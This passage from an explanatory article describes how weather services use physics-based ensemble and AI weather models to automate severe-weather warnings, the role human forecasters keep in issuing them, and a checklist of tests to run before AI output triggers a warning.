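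The prototype uses no AI weather model. It uses ensemble forecasts from four versions of the physics-based ICON model, ranging from a rapidly updated regional version that forecasts 14 hours ahead to the global version that forecasts seven days ahead. It applies fixed rules to each ensemble member to detect dangerous weather, then combines the results across members and models into a probability. It also adds details such as the worst plausible wind speed or temperature, and repeats the process whenever new forecasts arrive.

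The rules check each ensemble member separately, so a few members with frost still count even when the ensemble's average stays above freezing. AICON forecasts far enough ahead for the prototype to use, but it produces only one forecast, so the prototype couldn't derive probabilities from it in this way.

The prototype runs continuously, but only for research. The team has published case studies, but a full statistical test is still to come, so nobody knows yet how many of the prototype's seven-day warnings would be false alarms.

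Frequent updates can make warnings unstable. Hammelmann and colleagues, another team in the programme, work on thunderstorm warnings that update every five minutes, and found that the warning level can jump up and down before a storm. They smooth the level over several updates and round the start and end times. Korea's KMA has had similar trouble with the automatic radar-based phone alerts it has sent since 2022. It raised the threshold for its "rain starting" alert from 0.1 to 0.5 mm an hour to reduce false alarms.

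### The role of forecasters

*How scientists measure the atmosphere* (Berg, 2026) reports that meteorologists at DWD still check the models and decide when to issue a warning. DWD vice-president Renate Hagedorn said at AICON's launch that human advice remains decisive in critical situations, while AI automates routine products.

MeteoSwiss has partly automated its warnings for widespread heavy rain. Since the end of 2025, an algorithm has used ensemble forecasts to propose a warning each morning, with a level, area, period and expected amount of rain. A forecaster can accept, change or reject the proposal. Before issuing a warning, the forecaster adds text about likely impacts and what people should do. The algorithm saves work, and a person remains responsible for the result. Busy forecasters may accept proposals too readily, so the share they change or reject is worth tracking.

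Some of what forecasters do would be hard to automate with any weather model. In July 2026, the Czech Republic introduced a warning system in which fixed thresholds serve only as guidance and forecasters weigh the probability of an event against its expected impact. A gust can do more damage when trees are in leaf or a festival is under way. Ala told ERR News that human expertise improves on model forecasts by roughly 10 to 18%, although he didn't say how his agency measured this or whether it holds for extremes.

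### Checks before AI output triggers a warning

WMO's common tests are still in development, so a service that wants AI output to trigger warnings has to assemble its own checks. Researchers and weather services have between them suggested or adopted most of the ones it would need:

- Test the model on weather more extreme than its training data, as Zhang and colleagues propose, and count false alarms as well as misses, as Biegert and colleagues do.
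- Compare forecasts with weather stations as well as with an analysis, as Wessel and colleagues did for record heat.
- Look at physical consistency, robustness and performance in different regions and types of event, all of which WMO includes in the comparisons it is developing.
- Correct known biases before applying a threshold. KMA's team recommends this for heavy rain, and Dacre and colleagues' results make it just as necessary for strong winds.
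- Measure how much notice people would get before the event begins. Hamann and colleagues added this to their tests of COALITION-4 because standard scores don't show it.
- Prepare for missing or faulty input. COALITION-4 switches to a fallback automatically when its data are incomplete.
- Make sure that the warning level doesn't change with every update, as Hammelmann and colleagues try to do in Germany.
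- Keep a physics-based forecast for comparison and let a forecaster reject the warning, as DWD and MeteoSwiss do for weather more than an hour or so ahead.
- Repeat the tests whenever the AI model or the analysis it starts from changes. ECMWF's experience, as Clare and colleagues describe it, shows that a model can lose accuracy without any change to the network.

Retesting is probably the easiest check to neglect, especially for a small service that starts its AI model from another centre's analysis. The service would need advance notice of that centre's upgrades and enough test data to recheck its warning triggers before each one takes effect. ECMWF already publishes test data before its upgrades, but a five-month set, like the one Chantry and colleagues had, will rarely include a record heatwave.
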